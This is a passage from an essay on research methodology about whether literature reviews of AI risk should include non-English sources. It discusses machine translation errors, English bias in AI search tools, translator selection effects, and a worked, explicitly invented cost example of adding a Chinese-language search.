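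Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, found that what models extract is usually correct but often omits key information. Instructions written for the task improved the share of information found by up to 15%. Old documents cause other errors. In *Information Extraction of Doctoral Theses Using Two Different Large Language Models*, GPT-4o extracted text from every German thesis, including badly scanned paper ones, but often turned "ü" into "ii". It still interpreted the content correctly and fixed the spelling when it wrote a summary.

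All this evidence concerns facts such as the number of patients or the treatment they received. Someone coding texts on AI risk needs to know whether an author asserts that AI could destroy humanity, reports that others think so, or mentions the worry to dismiss it. Losing one hedging word in translation could reverse the label, and the coder could not tell from a fluent translation that the word was missing. New terms can also be hard to translate. Bowker, Amano and Burton-Jones point out in *Breaking Down Language Barriers to Reduce Information Privilege in Scholarly Communication* that some languages lack words for new concepts because researchers discuss them only in English. They recommend that linguists and specialists agree on terms, which translation tools can then use.

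### Whether cost is still a good reason

The team behind the AI Risk Repository excluded other languages because of the resources needed to retrieve and translate sources. Translation is now a weak reason, since a model can translate a long report in minutes for very little money. The team could have stored each risk in its original wording with a translation next to it. Reviewers have been slow to adopt AI tools in general. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (Scotti, Young and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,271 reviews from 2017 to 2024 and found that only about 5% explicitly reported using machine learning, mostly for screening.

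The argument that retrieval takes too much work is stronger, because people still have to write the query, get access to the databases, screen the results and check the translations. Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues cite an estimate that an environmental systematic map, which catalogues the studies on a topic, takes one experienced person 211 working days, 91 of them for screening. Amano's search in 17 languages took 38 people more than two years. The workload is therefore still a good reason not to search in every language, but it is a poor reason not to add one more language.

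### Whether AI search tools favour English

AI search tools may favor sources in English, so a reviewer may not be able to avoid most of this work by asking one for sources in every language. The clearest evidence of this preference comes from *Linguistic Nepotism*, in which Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) gave models a question in English with several relevant English documents. They then translated only the document that supported a given statement and measured how often each model picked it as the one to cite. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, picked it 85.9% of the time when it was in English, but 76.0% when it was in Spanish, 74.5% in Russian and 74.1% in Chinese.

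All six models that Ki and colleagues tested did best with English. Google Translate produced the other versions, so poor translation may explain part of the gap. The models also favoured documents in the language of the question, which suggests that a reviewer looking for Chinese sources should ask in Chinese.

Asking chatbots in the local language does not remove the problem. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories in February 2026. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other five languages. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Over 70% of all errors came from failing to find the right source, and the chatbots usually answered correctly once they had it. A better model with the same search engine might therefore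 help little.

The other audits give mixed results. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with three search engines on 1,901 news events. For people searching in their own country and language, 41.3% of the news sources from search engines were domestic, and the models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. For other users, the models sometimes gave more domestic news and sometimes less. The models were old and included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

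*Sources of Truth* (2026) tested AI tools on mental health questions in seven languages. The tools cited an average of 12.3 sources when answering in English and 9.2 in the other languages. ChatGPT cited none in 23% of its Japanese answers, while Perplexity varied little between languages. Even in Spanish, only 46.2% of citations led to local or Spanish-language pages. But *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), which translated 100 shopping questions into five languages, found that citations shifted towards the language of the question, though the size of the shift varied widely between tools.

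None of these studies tested searches for academic work on AI risk. The specialised research tools Elicit, Consensus and Undermind all use the same database, Semantic Scholar, according to Times Higher Education's *Beyond search how AI agents are redefining research*, so trying all three does little to widen the search. Of the four tools that Moulaison-Sandy and colleagues tested, only OpenRead let users choose the language of the sources. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of AI literature search, itself covers only publications in English, which it lists as a limitation. AI tools can suggest articles that a database search missed, but the measured differences are too large for a reviewer to treat their results as a fair sample.

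### Translators and what they choose

English readers know about much of the Chinese debate because a few people translated it. As a graduate student at Oxford, Jeffrey Ding started ChinAI, a newsletter with weekly translations of Chinese writing on AI. CSET publishes English translations of Chinese laws, strategies and research, mainly for American policymakers. Concordia AI uses Chinese sources to write English reports on AI safety in China.

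Human translators can find out how an author is regarded, which readers cannot learn from a machine translation of the text. Before recommending Zhao Tingyang's essay on superintelligence, for example, Ding asked a professor of political philosophy about Zhao's standing in China.

But translation adds a second stage of selection, after selection by databases. Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend passed the essay along, and gave it a full issue because it seemed particularly important. That is a sensible way to edit a newsletter, but essays chosen this way can't show what Chinese philosophers usually write.

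In a hypothetical example, Chinese authors publish 100 essays on the future of AI, and 20 of them warn of catastrophe. Translators who want to show foreigners that China has a safety debate pick ten of the 20 warnings and four of the other 80. English readers then see 14 essays, of which 71% warn of catastrophe, compared with 20% of the original 100. Translators looking for signs of Chinese ambition could create the opposite impression just as easily.

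Concordia AI's purpose is to promote AI safety, so it has a reason to notice Chinese concern, but its reports are not necessarily one-sided. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) presents one of them as evidence against a foreign belief that China is uninterested in the risks. It also includes the report's findings that China had made no major state investment in safety research and that most Chinese work concerned existing models rather than more advanced ones.

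A translation project could reduce the problem by occasionally translating a few articles drawn at random from a database. Readers could then compare these with the articles the project chose.

### An example: adding Chinese to a review

Suppose an English-only review of catastrophic AI risk has found 160 relevant articles, and 80 of them treat loss of control as a serious possibility. The team wants to know whether most authors share this view, so it adds Chinese journal articles. The numbers in this example are invented, except the screening speed of 80 papers an hour, which is within the typical range of 60 to 120 given in *Human-Comparable Sensitivity of Large Language Models in Identifying Eligible Studies*.

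Two native speakers write a query and test it on ten articles they have set aside. The query returns 2,400 records, including nine of the ten articles. A program that works in Chinese sorts the records by likely relevance, and the two speakers start reading from the top.

| Step | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write and test the query | Two people | 20 |
| Screen titles and abstracts | 1,500 records, two readers | 37.5 |
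| Read full texts | 120 articles, two readers, 20 minutes each | 80 |
| Code the articles kept | 40 articles, two readers, one hour each | 80 |
| Check machine translations of key passages | 40 articles, 30 minutes each | 20 |
| Settle disagreements and write up | | 12.5 |
| Total | | 250 |

The total is about 31 working days, or 15% of the 211 days for a systematic map.

The stopping rule has two parts. The readers continue down the list until they find 50 irrelevant records in a row, which here happens after 1,200 records. They then read a random sample of 300 from the remaining 1,200. If any of the 300 is relevant, they go back to the list and later draw a new sample.

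If none of the sampled records is relevant, the team can estimate how many relevant records it may have missed. Each unread record had a one-in-four chance of being in the sample. If 11 relevant records had remained unread, the chance of drawing none of them would have been about 0.75¹¹, or 4%. The team can therefore be about 95% confident that it has missed no more than ten. This estimate covers only records that the query returned, so the test with the ten known articles matters too.

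Of the 40 Chinese articles, 12 treat loss of control as a serious possibility. Adding the English articles brings the total to 92 of 200, or 46%. If the search missed ten articles that all take this position, the total would be 102 of 210, or 49%. That is still fewer than half, so the team can stop without reading the remaining 900 records. It would have to read them if ten missed articles could change that result. The team should also publish the Chinese and English results separately, because the combined figure depends on how thoroughly it searched in each language.

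### Keeping the search in English

A team with little time can search only in English, state that limit and make a narrower claim. "Half of the English-language articles we found treat loss of control as a serious possibility" is true however many Chinese articles exist. The term "English-language" belongs in the title or abstract, because many readers read no further.

Wang and Moody recommend that reviewers leave the language filter off during the search and exclude other languages during screening, so that readers can see how many records the rule removed. This takes very little extra work, though the count is only a lower limit because an English query misses articles with no English in their record. Of the 121 teams in Wang and Moody's sample that explicitly planned to accept only English, 51 planned to filter out other languages during the search.

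Adding one language can also make a review less balanced. *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure* accepted only English articles and says this skewed the results towards English-speaking countries, which supplied around 30% of them. It also argues that adding French or Spanish would have favoured some countries over others. A review of AI risk that added only Chinese could similarly include nothing from Latin America or Japan and leave readers thinking of two blocs. Reporting each language separately mostly solves this, because readers can see which languages the review covers.

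Wang and Moody think reviewers have an ethical duty to include work in other languages, even if it changes no conclusion, because the dominance of English already puts researchers who work in those languages at a disadvantage. That is a good reason for journals and funders to pay for wider searches, but a small team still has to decide whether a Chinese search or a second English one would be a better use of 250 hours.

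Searching only English sources, and stating that limit, suits questions about technical work, most of which appears in English anyway. It isn't enough for a team that wants to write about "experts" or "the literature" without qualification, or to say that nobody has proposed an idea. Even a few hours of searching by a native speaker of another language would be a useful test of that last kind of claim.
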